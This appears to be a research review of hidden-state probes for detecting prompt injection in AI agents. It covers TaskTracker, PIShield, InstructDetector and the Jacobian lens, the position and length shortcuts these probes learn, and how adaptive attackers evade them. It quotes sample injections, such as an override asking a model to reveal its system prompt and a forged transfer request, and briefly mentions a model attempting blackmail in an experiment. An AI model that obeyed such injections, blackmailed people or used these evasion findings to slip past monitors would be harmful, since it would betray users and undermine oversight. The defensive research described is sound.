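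TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues presented in *Get my drift?* (2024), was the first detector to look for injected commands in a model's hidden states. It reads the last token's hidden state h twice, once when the model has only the user's request and once when it has also read the outside text. A linear probe then classifies the difference

Δ = h(request and outside text) − h(request)

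Suppose one user wants a summary and another wants a translation, and a hidden state has only two numbers. For the summary, the state is (6, 1) before the model reads a page and (6.4, 3.1) after it reads one with an injected command. For the translation, the state is (1, 4) before and (1.3, 4.1) after a clean page. The second number ends up higher for the clean page, but only because the translation request had already made it high. Subtracting the state before each page from the state after it gives (0.4, 2.1) for the injected page and (0.3, 0.1) for the clean one, so the second number is now much higher for the injected page.

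The system prompt and the user's request affect both readings, so the subtraction cancels much of their effect, but it doesn't cancel anything that the outside text brings in. An injected command makes a page longer and adds a question or an order to it, and the difference can reflect these changes even if the model never treats the text as a command.

The original results were very good. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained their probes on Wikipedia paragraphs with harmless extra tasks inserted, such as trivia questions. They tested the probes on new material that included jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks. The AUROC at the best layer was at least 0.99 on each of six models. On a harder private collection of about 13,000 cases, which included long documents and several languages, a probe scored 0.934, below the 0.959 of Microsoft's commercial classifier. Retraining the probe on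 similar data raised its score to 0.989.

In one check by Abdelnabi and colleagues, the results depended heavily on which layer was probed. On the small model Phi-3 3.8B, a probe at layer 7 scored 0.999 when each injected paragraph contained an order to answer a second question about that paragraph and the clean paragraphs had no such question. The researchers then worked the same questions into the clean paragraphs as ordinary prose, for example after the words "you may be wondering". The layer 7 probe fell to 0.577, close to chance, but a probe at layer 15 still scored 0.989. The earlier probe had mostly detected the presence of a question, while the later one distinguished a question put to the model from one that was part of the text. Even so, the researchers wrote that it was unclear what the hidden states capture.

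### Passing the test without the model

Each TaskTracker test used one request and one block of text. An agent reads many tool results in a row, which gives a probe more cues to rely on. Kale and Vishwanath used six open models and about 23,000 AgentDojo runs per model to examine the usual way of testing probes on agents. Their standard probe follows the exposure probe of Dong and colleagues and uses the other moments of attacked runs as negative examples.

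Positives and negatives therefore tend to come at different points in a run. The start of a run, before the agent has used any tool, is always negative. To test how well such cues separate positives from negatives, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that require no access to the model. Four describe position: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool results so far, and whether the latest message is a tool result. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool result, and all tool results together.

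This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on applications it had seen in training and 0.91 to 0.96 on new ones. The standard probes, which use thousands of numbers from inside the model, scored 0.97 to 1.00. Using position alone gave an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86.

Testing on held-out data can't show whether a probe detects the injection or its surroundings, because position and length predict the label there too. AgentDojo places its attacks at predictable moments, so a probe that recognises those moments will also do well on an application absent from its training data. Real attacks can come at other moments.

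### Twins, look-alikes and harmless instructions

Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with altered versions of the same moment. In one of their cases, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill file contains a block of text, signed with the user's name, that asks for a transfer to the attacker's account. The altered versions are:

- a clean twin, which is the same moment in a run without an attack, so that the file contains only the bill
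- a harmless look-alike, which keeps the block and the signature but replaces the request with a notice that a planning review has moved to Friday
- a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop
- a plain-text attack, which keeps the request for the transfer but drops the block around it.

A good probe should flag the original attack and the plain-text attack but none of the harmless versions. At the default threshold of 0.5, the standard probes flagged nearly everything. In familiar applications, they flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins, 98% of the look-alikes and 90% of the harmless instructions.

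To remedy this, Kale and Vishwanath changed the training data. They added clean twins and look-alikes as matched negatives, which share an attack's position or formatting but not its request. They also added the other moments of clean runs as negatives and plain-text attacks as positives. With these additions, position and formatting no longer predict the label by themselves. The table gives medians over the six models. The middle row of each group shows the new classifier, which is linear and more strongly regularised, trained without the new data.

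| Applications | Probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | Standard | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Familiar | New classifier, standard data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| Familiar | New classifier, matched negatives | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
| New | Standard | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% |
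| New | New classifier, standard data | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% |
| New | New classifier, matched negatives | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the new data removed most of the false alarms with almost no loss in detection. The improvement on harmless instructions is the most encouraging result, because none of the probes were trained on them.

Each kind of matched negative mainly removed the shortcut it targeted. Adding only twins to the standard data lowered the share of flagged twins from 57% to 22% but left 89% of look-alikes flagged. Adding only look-alikes cut the share of flagged look-alikes to 12% but left 37% of twins flagged. Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions helped much less than adding twins, so a clean example is evidently most useful when it comes from the same moment as an attack.

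The repair was also incomplete. All the look-alikes used in training were formatted like the signed block. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices after other phrases typical of attacks, such as "TODO:", the retrained probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% of ordinary look-alikes.

In new applications, the retrained probe still raised few false alarms but detected fewer attacks, flagging only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold. This was partly because its scores were lower overall, so Kale and Vishwanath also compared the probes at the threshold where each flagged 5% of clean twins. At those thresholds, matched negatives raised detection of the original attacks from 30% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B and from 78% to 96% on Qwen3-8B. They made no difference on gpt-oss-20b and slightly lowered detection on two Nemotron models. On Qwen3.5-9B, both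 probes detected few attacks (23% and 31%). Training on three applications instead of two did not help.

### The cost of false alarms

Companies can use a probe as a first filter that sends suspicious tool results to a slower check, such as a second language model. Since attacks are rare, how often the slower check runs depends mostly on the probe's false-positive rate.

Suppose an agent service handles a million tool results, of which 10,000 (1%) contain attacks. With a false-positive rate of 30%, the probe raises 297,000 false alarms on the 990,000 harmless results. Even if it catches every attack, only about 3% of its alarms are real, and checking them all at one second each takes 85 hours. With a false-positive rate of 1%, there are 9,900 false alarms. If the probe still catches every attack, about half of its alarms are real, and checking them all takes five and a half hours.

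A false-alarm rate of 30% is realistic for a careless set-up. At the default threshold, the standard probes flagged between 18% and 35% of normal tool results in familiar applications, and the retrained probes flagged between 3% and 14%. Kale and Vishwanath estimate a median of 315,000 checks per million tool results for the standard probes and 74,000 for the retrained ones. Estimated attack rates for web pages are below 1%, so an even smaller share of the alarms there would be real.

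A stricter threshold reduces the number of checks any probe triggers but lets more attacks through. Kale and Vishwanath set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of the normal tool results from its training applications. In familiar applications, the standard probes then caught a median of 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the retrained probes caught 95%. Both kinds triggered about 20,000 checks per million. Most of the improvement came from the new classifier, which caught 91% without the new data.

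With the threshold set on a new application's own normal traffic, the standard probes caught 87% of these attacks and the retrained ones caught 74%, with a similar number of checks. Only 1% of normal results exceed this threshold, which is high enough to exclude most clean twins and so hides much of the shortcut. The standard probes' advantage depends on what the normal traffic contains. If a quarter of the normal results included a harmless instruction, the standard probes would need an estimated 54,000 checks per million at this threshold, compared with 33,000 for the retrained ones. Operators whose agents read mostly data may therefore need only a standard probe and a well-chosen threshold, while those whose agents read mostly email probably need the matched negatives.

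### Four controls on a computer-use agent

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) had found a similar problem a few months earlier in an agent that operates websites from screenshots, reported in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. They replayed 80 recorded browsing sessions through the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and injected a command into one step of each. In the main version, the command was on a banner drawn over the screenshot. On 20 test sessions, a linear probe separated the steps with banners from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.998.

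Their first control was a classifier on four numbers: the step, the length of the session, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. It scored 0.614 on banners, which add almost no text. On commands hidden in the page's text or in a tool result, it scored 1.000, well above the probe's 0.705 and 0.771. But the perfect score follows from the design, because the last number is zero for every clean step and positive for every injected one. A monitor in real use has no clean version to compare with. Kale and Vishwanath's baseline uses only numbers available during a run, so it is stronger evidence that a probe could succeed by relying on position and length.

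The other three controls kept the banner's position, font and colour but changed its content. Li and colleagues applied the same probe to them without retraining it.

| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of injected commands against this banner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injected command | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

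The probe's confidence was the same for gibberish as for an injected command, and it could not rank one above the other. It did distinguish both from an empty rectangle, so it seems to respond mainly to the presence of text on a banner, regardless of its content.

With 20 cases per comparison, the test could have missed a moderate difference between commands and gibberish (the 95% interval runs from 0.327 to 0.647). The scrambled text also kept the punctuation and capitalization typical of the attacks. The probe scored the injected command above the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 sessions, so it may have picked up some of the meaning. But that comparison used only five different harmless instructions, any of which might have differed from the attacks in some superficial way.

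The probes for hidden text did worse. When Li and colleagues replaced the injected text with harmless text of about the same length, the probes scored the harmless text higher in 70% of sessions for page text and 85% for tool results.

### Larger training sets and unfamiliar datasets

Dong and colleagues replied that a probe trained on so few sessions is especially likely to learn shortcuts. They trained probes for Qwen3-8B on sets of increasing size and compared the AUROC on the training data with that on unfamiliar attacks, applications and system prompts. With little data, the training score rose quickly while the score on unfamiliar data lagged, but the gap narrowed as the training set grew. The probe trained on the most data also scored 0.965 on two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn, without retraining.

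The small gap between training and test performance is good evidence that the probe hasn't memorised its training set. It doesn't address Kale and Vishwanath's point that some shortcuts work equally well on training and test data. A probe that relied on position would also show a small gap, and the seven-number classifier performed almost as well on new applications. The score of 0.965 on other benchmarks is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how well position and length alone would do there.

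Other shortcuts do fail on new data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of jailbreaks, injections, harmful requests and ordinary text. Many of these datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can label their prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. For example, it could learn that anything formatted like an email from the Enron collection is safe.

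Fomin compared two ways of testing a probe on Llama-3.1-8B. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.996. When he held out one dataset at a time for testing, it fell to 0.912. On three other models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. The results on a given dataset were also unpredictable. With InjecAgent left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the one on Qwen3.5-2B caught none.

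A separate classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, using interpretable features computed from the hidden states. The shortcut was therefore available, but Fomin doesn't claim that it caused the drop. He identified 14 of the probe's 50 most important features as dependent on particular datasets, and removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features compensated. The drop was also large on datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts. Unfamiliar attacks probably explain some of the drop. A new dataset may contain a kind of attack that the training data lacked, and even a probe with no shortcuts would detect it less reliably.

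Removing information about the source dataset doesn't solve the problem either. When Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, detection improved by 21.4 percentage points on one collection of email injections but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, and overall accuracy fell slightly. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps identify an attack. None of the seven standard remedies he tried came close to closing the gap.

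Asking the model to classify the input can make a probe somewhat more accurate. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), David and Fomin added a sentence making this request after the user's message and applied their probe to the hidden state at the end of that sentence. On datasets left out of training, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B, but hardly at all on a Qwen model that was already close to the maximum. Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", without saying what the letters meant, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so the benefit can't come mainly from reminding the model what an attack is. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

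### What the probes still detect

The standard probes picked up part of the injection. In familiar applications, they ranked attacks above clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87, even though they flagged most of both. This can happen when a probe scores most attacks near 0.99 and most twins near 0.8, which ranks them well, but a threshold of 0.5 flags both groups. On the same comparison, the seven-number classifier reached only 0.65 to 0.75, so the extra length of an injected tool result can't account for all of the probes' success.

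With matched negatives, the median rose to 0.98. The retrained probes flagged 96% of plain-text attacks and only 11% of look-alikes, so they could distinguish a request for a transfer from a notice about a meeting even when only the notice had an attack's formatting. Some of this performance may come from memorised details, since AgentDojo uses the same attacker's bank account throughout its banking tasks. On new applications, which share no such details, matched negatives improved the ranking only from 0.90 to 0.92.

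It is less clear that the probes needed the model's hidden states. Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple filter that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool result. With the matched data, it ranked attacks above their twins with an AUROC of 0.99 in both familiar and new applications. The probes were better at ranking plain-text attacks, which lacked the familiar formatting, in new applications (0.85 against 0.78). Their thresholds also carried over much better. With thresholds set on the training applications, the probes caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in new applications, while the word filter caught 38%. Hidden states are thus useful to a detector, but a high score on AgentDojo's usual attacks is weak evidence that a model represents more than the wording of the text.

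The comparisons by Kale and Vishwanath and by Li and colleagues also keep the user's request fixed, so they can't show whether a probe's output depends on what the user wanted. A probe that flagged every request for a bank transfer would pass most of these tests.

Abdelnabi and colleagues came closer to testing this with a second version of TaskTracker, which measures how far the model's state moves when it reads the outside text. On Mixtral 8x7B, the average distance was 0.55 for clean paragraphs and 1.57 for injected ones. They also had the model summarise 1,000 real chat conversations, which are full of instructions to a chatbot but contain no attack. The distance was 1.15 with a prompt that only described the text as a conversation, and fell to 0.54 with a prompt that included a firm instruction to ignore any instructions in the conversation. The conversations were the same in both cases,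 so in this test the distance depended on how the model was supposed to treat the text as well as on the text itself.

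## Whether an alarm means that an attack is present or that it is working

Even a detector that responds only to injected commands does not show whether the model will obey them. Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, examined this by measuring five internal signals on the same prompts and scoring obeyed and ignored injections separately. The signals are Attention Tracker's measure of diverted attention, a role probe, the exposure probe of Dong and colleagues, and one signal each from the detector PIShield and a method called the Jacobian lens.

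### PIShield and InstructDetector

An injected command is an instruction, while most documents that an assistant processes contain few instructions. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *PIShield* that a model trained to follow instructions should represent the two kinds of text differently. They gave the model only the outside text, without the user's task, and applied a linear probe to the hidden state of the last token. Using 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 texts with an inserted instruction, they trained a probe at every layer and kept the layer that was most accurate on a held-out fifth of the data.

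In tests by Zou and colleagues, PIShield wrongly flagged an average of 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of attacks. The clean texts were mostly material such as reading passages and exam questions, which rarely contain instructions. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may flag legitimate instructions. It can't check whether an instruction fits the user's request because it isn't given the request.

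PIShield did not work at any layer of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no instruction training. This is hard to reconcile with the strong exposure signals that Dong and colleagues found in two Qwen base models. The two studies used different models and tests. Dong and colleagues used agent runs, in which position and text length also help to predict exposure, and a base model can represent both.

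*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Tongyu Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes InstructDetector, which uses gradients as well as hidden states. The detector pairs the outside text with the reply "Sure", a typical response to an instruction, and computes how each weight in an attention layer would have to change to make this reply more likely. A small neural network, trained on 200 examples, then classifies these gradients together with the last token's hidden state. On the test data least like its training data, the detector was 96.9% accurate, compared with 96.2% using hidden states alone, so the gradients added little. Its training labels, like PIShield's, record whether the text contains an instruction, not whether the model would obey it.

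### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the Jacobian lens to find out which words a hidden state makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. A small change to a hidden state at layer ℓ changes the final-layer hidden states at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these effects. Gurnee and colleagues average it over many token positions in 1,000 ordinary prompts:

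J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The averaging keeps the effects that a hidden state has in general and removes those that depend on one particular context. To read a hidden state h, the researchers apply the averaged matrix and then the model's own last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

scores = W · norm(J_ℓ h)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and W has one row of weights per token. Suppose h = (1, 2) and J_ℓ swaps the two numbers, giving (2, 1). If the row for "fake" is (1, 0) and the row for "invoice" is (0, 1), "fake" scores 2 and "invoice" scores 1 without the rescaling. The lens therefore lists "fake" first, even if neither word appears in the text or the reply.

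The lens needs no examples of attacks, but it covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. It also doesn't show how the model will act on a concept. In the example where Claude Opus 4.5 silently registered "fake" and "injection", the search results falsely claimed that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left this claim out of its reply but reported invented research progress. Gurnee and colleagues describe false news in the results but no command, so the lens may have picked up a general distrust of the text.

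Gupta and Tembey turned the lens into a detector by training a classifier on how prominently attack-related words appear in the lens's readings. The six main words were "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison", which also dominated the reading from Claude. Some of the readings come from the first 20 tokens of the model's reply, so the detector can't produce a result before the reply begins.

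### Two detectors with the same overall score

The test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with 2,000 attacks for each. Every prompt was a single user message that stated a task and then gave "external content", such as a support ticket or meeting notes. The models had no tools and did not reason before replying. GPT-5.6-luna judged each reply twice. Another pass settled 645 cases, out of the original 4,000, in which the judgments conflicted or looked unreliable. In the final set, Qwen obeyed 800 attacks and Gemma obeyed 569.

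The table gives the AUROC of each signal for separating obeyed or ignored attacks from the same 1,000 clean prompts.

| Signal | Qwen: obeyed | Qwen: ignored | Gemma: obeyed | Gemma: ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
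| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

In both models, Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and the role probe detected obeyed attacks better than ignored ones, while the Jacobian lens and PIShield detected ignored attacks better. Even the smallest difference, 0.046 for the role probe on Gemma, is larger than its margin of error.

An overall score doesn't show this split. On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker have nearly identical AUROCs over all attacks, 0.793 and 0.794, but only because 40% of the attacks worked. The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for obeyed and ignored attacks, weighted by the number of attacks in each group. If each detector's AUROC within each group had stayed the same but only 10% of attacks had worked, PIShield would have scored 0.87 and Attention Tracker 0.72. If 90% had worked, they would have scored 0.66 and 0.92. A comparison of detectors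 therefore depends partly on how vulnerable the tested model is.

PIShield assigned an average probability of 0.86 to attacks that Qwen ignored and 0.59 to attacks that Qwen obeyed. An operator who checked the alarms from the highest score down would therefore tend to start with attacks that had already failed.

### Why recognition might be strongest where attacks fail

Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and the Jacobian lens detect that the model has recognised an attack, while the other three signals detect that the attack is influencing the response. A model may resist an attack because it has recognised it, so signals of recognition could be strongest when attacks fail.

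The blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides some causal evidence that silent recognition can restrain a model, although the effect was small. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs with its patterns for suspicion switched off, compared with none before. Those patterns reflected suspicion of a staged test, so recognizing an injection may not restrain a model the same way.

A simpler explanation is the wording of the attacks. Qwen ignored one attack with instructions to drop all rules, enter "unrestricted expert mode" and reveal its hidden system prompt. It obeyed another, an internal note in a support ticket with instructions to provide administrator addresses and account-naming rules instead of a normal summary. A blatant attack may be easy to detect and also easy to refuse because the model was trained on many like it. Detection and refusal would then occur together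 even if the detected signal played no part in the refusal.

The detectors' training data may also have contributed. Only PIShield and the Jacobian lens detector learned from pairs of clean and injected prompts. Each used 680 pairs for training and 170 for validation, so they may well have used the same pairs. If most of those pairs contained blatant attacks, both detectors would be best at finding those.

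The exposure probe is hard to fit into Gupta and Tembey's explanation. Like PIShield, it was trained on labels for whether an injection is present, and it reads a token at the end of the prompt. It reads an earlier layer than PIShield (18 versus 24 in Qwen, 10 versus 20 in Gemma), so it is no closer to the response. Yet it was better at detecting obeyed attacks. The most obvious remaining difference is that it was trained on AgentDojo, where attacks often pose as messages from the user. It may respond more to that kind of persuasive wording than to signs of an attack in general.

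The Jacobian lens detector reads the first 20 tokens of the reply, and a model that refuses an injected command often begins with the refusal. Some of the recognition the detector finds in failed attacks may therefore just be the refusal that the model is already writing. PIShield reads only the prompt, so its result is better evidence.

The Gemma results also need more caution than the Qwen ones. To get more successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey added text to some failed attacks telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request, then replaced the originals with the altered versions that worked. These versions make up 7% of the obeyed attacks on Qwen and 41% on Gemma, but none of the ignored attacks on either model. A signal that only responds to the added text would therefore look like a signal of obedience on Gemma. This could explain why the exposure probe's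 gap between obeyed and ignored attacks is 0.239 on Gemma but only 0.061 on Qwen.

The researchers also had to adapt every method to a single prompt format. They gave PIShield the user's task along with the outside text, which the original version doesn't do, and applied the exposure probe to single messages instead of long agent runs. The scores are therefore weak evidence about which original detector is best, but the adaptations don't obviously explain why the same split appeared in both models.

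### Probes trained on exposure and probes trained on success

Training a probe directly on the outcome might seem the obvious way to predict obedience. Dong and colleagues compared three kinds of label on Qwen3-8B and scored each probe on its own kind of label, over four sets of unfamiliar settings:

- Probes trained to detect an injected command in the latest tool result had AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976.
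- Probes trained to detect one anywhere earlier in the context had AUROCs of 0.874 to 0.932.
- Probes trained on whether the attack eventually succeeded had AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891.

The lower scores for success don't necessarily mean that the model represents its own decision poorly. An agent may obey the attack several turns after the point at which the probe reads its hidden state. The outcome can also depend on chance, because the agents in these runs picked their words partly at random.

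An AUROC of 0.89 for success doesn't show that a probe detects obedience, because a probe that detects only exposure could score as high. Suppose that 20 of 100 turns come after an injected command and that the agent obeys in five of them. A probe that detected exposure perfectly, but had no information about obedience, would rank those five turns above all 80 clean ones and above the 15 resisted ones half the time. Its AUROC for success would be 0.92.

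A fairer test leaves out the clean prompts and compares attacks the model obeyed with attacks it resisted. Qin and colleagues' breach probe did well on such a test, so at least on short tasks, attention patterns contain information about whether an attack works that a presence detector misses.

### What the split means for three of the views

The role probe only modestly supports the view that models judge authority by how text sounds. On Gemma, the probe's readings differed little between obeyed and ignored attacks. Gupta and Tembey also put the outside content in the user's message, without tool tags, so the test can't show whether a model mistakes a tool result for a message from the user, which is the error that matters most for agents.

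The results for PIShield and the Jacobian lens are some evidence against the view that models often recognise an attack and obey it anyway. If that were common, both signals should be about as strong in obeyed attacks as in ignored ones. On Gemma, the Jacobian lens barely distinguished obeyed attacks from clean prompts, so it gave little sign that the model represented those attacks as suspicious. But PIShield still detected the same attacks with an AUROC of 0.821. Gemma may have represented that the text contained an instruction without representing the instruction as suspicious. This weaker version of the view fits both results.

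Attention Tracker's scores are the best evidence for the view that models obey the command that draws their attention. When Qwen obeyed an attack, the user's task received an average of 19% of the attention that the selected heads split between the task and the outside content, compared with 53% when Qwen ignored the attack.

However, Qin and colleagues found that attention can also shift when an attack fails. Length could matter too, because a longer text has more tokens that can receive attention. When Zou and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on two collections of long documents, it flagged 98% of the clean documents in one and 99% in the other. Gupta and Tembey list length among the differences that might explain their own results.

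### Signals for blocking and signals for logging

An operator who logs attacks needs a detector that catches every attempt, including those that fail. The operator can still learn from a failed attack who is being targeted and how, and the attacker may word the next one better. PIShield suits logging because it was the best of the five at detecting attacks that the model ignored, and in its original form it takes about 0.03 seconds per text. The operator could also use the Jacobian lens detector for logging, but it would have to interrupt a reply to stop an attack.

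Blocking has a different drawback. If a model resists 95 of 100 injected emails, a system that blocks all 100 prevents five hijackings but denies users 95 correct summaries the model would have written. Qin and colleagues measure this drawback as the share of resisted attacks that a defence rejects anyway. To keep that share low, the system needs a signal that is strong when the model is about to obey the injected command and weak otherwise.

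Of the five signals, Attention Tracker came closest to this on both models. But it was nearly useless on AgentDojo in Kawasaki and Lee's tests, so its success on single messages doesn't justify relying on it for agents. A probe trained on the target model's own successes and failures, like Qin and colleagues' breach probe, is more promising, although it still needs testing on long agent runs. Gupta and Tembey set no thresholds, so it is unclear how many obeyed attacks any of the five signals would catch at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

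The right choice also depends on what the agent can do. Before the agent makes a payment or deletes a file, it makes sense to block the action on any sign of an injection, because wrongly predicting that the model will resist does far more harm than leaving a task unfinished.

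## Whether detectors withstand attackers who adapt

A detector that blocks today's attacks well may fail once attackers learn about it and adapt their attacks to it. How well it resists them depends on what they already know and what they learn from each attempt. Some attackers see only whether the model obeyed. Others can run both the model and the detector on their own computers and read the detector's score for any text.

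### Attacks adapted only to the model

Dong and colleagues' exposure probes did very well against an attacker who adapted to the model but not to the probe. An automated attacker reworded injected commands until agents obeyed them. On Qwen3-8B, 789 of 3,864 reworded commands succeeded, and on Gemma-4-31B, 535 of 1,641 did. They applied their existing probes to 500 successful runs from each model and got AUROCs of 0.999 on Qwen and 0.992 on Gemma. In a second test, they added to every injected command a request that the model not represent the attack internally, and the AUROCs were 1.000 on Qwen and 0.956 on Gemma.

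A command can therefore become more persuasive without becoming harder to detect. But the attacker never saw the probe's score and had no reason to lower it. In the second test, the added sentence may even have helped the probe by putting another instruction to a model into the tool result. Rewording also leaves the attack at the same point in the run, so a probe that relies partly on position would still work.

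Dong and colleagues picked each model's best layer after seeing the results, as they did in their main experiment. Gemma's best layer moved from layer 53 to layer 7, and an operator would have to choose a layer in advance.

### A public contest against known detectors

People are a harder test than this kind of automated search. Anthropic reports that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public test of detectors against people, a contest that Microsoft ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. The contest's 839 participants sent 461,640 emails, 208,095 of them distinct, to a simulated email assistant.

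An email succeeded only if the assistant retrieved it, no detector flagged it, and the assistant then sent the right message to the right address. Fewer than 1% of the emails in the first phase met all these conditions.

Participants knew much more than most real attackers do. The organisers explained how each defence worked and pointed them to papers and, where available, the trained detectors. After every attempt, participants learned whether they had evaded the detector and whether the assistant had sent anything. The organisers kept the system prompt and the exact tool names secret.

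The contest included three detectors:

- TaskTracker, which probes how a model's hidden states change when it reads outside text
- Prompt Shield, a text classifier that Microsoft uses in its products
- a language model that judged whether each email contained an injection.

A fourth defence, spotlighting, marks the emails as outside text and tells the assistant not to follow instructions in them, but it does not detect anything. TaskTracker used an open Phi-3 model to read the emails, even when the assistant was GPT-4o-mini, whose hidden states only OpenAI can see.

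The table shows how many of the teams that tried each defence eventually beat it. Except in the last column, the figures are for GPT-4o-mini on the most complex level, where the attacker had to extract a profit forecast from another email. The last column covers all levels and both assistants in the first phase.

| Defence | Teams that beat it | Average attempts before first success |
| --- | --- | --- |
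| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All four together | 17% | – |

TaskTracker stopped more teams than the text classifier but fewer than the judge, which needs much more compute. Teams beat GPT-4o-mini least often on the simplest level, which had only two emails.

The average numbers of attempts include only teams that succeeded. Those teams' counts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 519 for TaskTracker, so a few persistent teams probably raised the average and a typical successful team needed fewer tries. Even 159 attempts would be feasible for an automated attacker like Gray Swan's, which made 200 per scenario.

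### Newer versions of TaskTracker

After the contest, the organisers ran several detectors on every distinct email that had made the assistant call its email tool. There were 25,323 such emails from the first phase and 3,688 from the second. The table shows the share each detector caught.

| Detector | First-phase emails | Second-phase emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier, original version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
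| Text classifier, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3.5 MoE | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The three versions of TaskTracker were trained on the same data, so the improvement comes from the models whose hidden states they read. The contest included the newer versions only in its second phase. Attackers did not write the first-phase emails to evade them, so their results on those emails do not show whether they withstand attackers who adapt.

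Second-phase participants faced the newer versions, and some still got past them. A screenshot of the leaderboard shows that on the simplest level, 13 teams beat the Phi-4 version when the assistant was Phi-3, and three beat it when the assistant was GPT-4o-mini. The share of emails caught includes all the drafts that failed, but an attacker needs only one that works. The replay also can't have matched the live contest exactly, because the Phi-4 version missed only 0.2% of the replayed second-phase emails, or about seven, fewer than the number of teams that beat it.

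The detectors' false-alarm rates also differed. With the contest's settings, the text classifier flagged none of 1,000 real office emails from the Enron collection, while the judge flagged 5.0% and two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%. The classifier might have caught more attacks with a looser threshold.

Combining defences helped most. In the second phase, no attacker got past all of them together when the assistant was GPT-4o-mini. But the organisers had changed several defences at once, so it is unclear which change mattered. The combination is also more disruptive, since 10% of the Enron emails were flagged by at least one detector.

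### Whether hiding makes an attack weaker

If detectors respond to the same features that make a model obey, an attack that evades them should be less likely to work. The contest results seem to fit this. In the first phase, the assistant called its email tool for about 34,000 of 183,000 detected emails (19%), but for only 7,200 of 180,000 undetected ones (4%). Abdelnabi and colleagues take this as a sign of a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attack's goal.

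The comparison is weaker than it looks because the undetected group includes emails that were never attempts to hide an attack. Participants sometimes sent harmless emails to see how the defences responded. The organisers used a language model to label the remaining distinct emails from the first phase. It labelled about 9,500 as containing no injection and another 24,000 as uncertain. Together these make up roughly a fifth of the distinct emails. If the same share holds for all submissions, and all these emails went undetected, excluding them would raise the undetected group's rate from 4% to about 7%.

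Spotlighting distorts the comparison too. Settings with spotlighting alone had no detector, so the organisers' records count every email in them as undetected. Spotlighting also makes the assistant less likely to call the tool, and with Phi-3 it stopped almost every attack outside the simplest level. The spotlighting-only settings made up a fifth of the total. If they received a fifth of the emails and none of those triggered the tool, leaving them out would also raise the rate to about 7%. In the most extreme case, where the two groups of emails don't overlap, removing both would raise it to about 21% and close the gap.

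The true effect is probably smaller than that, so evading the detector may still have put participants at some disadvantage. A better test would compare one team's successive drafts in one setting, before and after the drafts began to evade the detector. The published data include the team, setting and time of each submission, so researchers could run this test.

### Attackers with full access

An attacker who has a detector's weights can calculate how a change in the text would affect the detector's score. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* tested such an attacker against the layer-24 detector on Qwen3-4B, which had separated attacks from harmless questions with an AUROC of 0.993. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless questions, the detector's recall, the share of attacks it caught, fell from 100% to 48%, and the model still obeyed the attacks. An ordinary text classifier's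 recall fell only from 63% to 60%.

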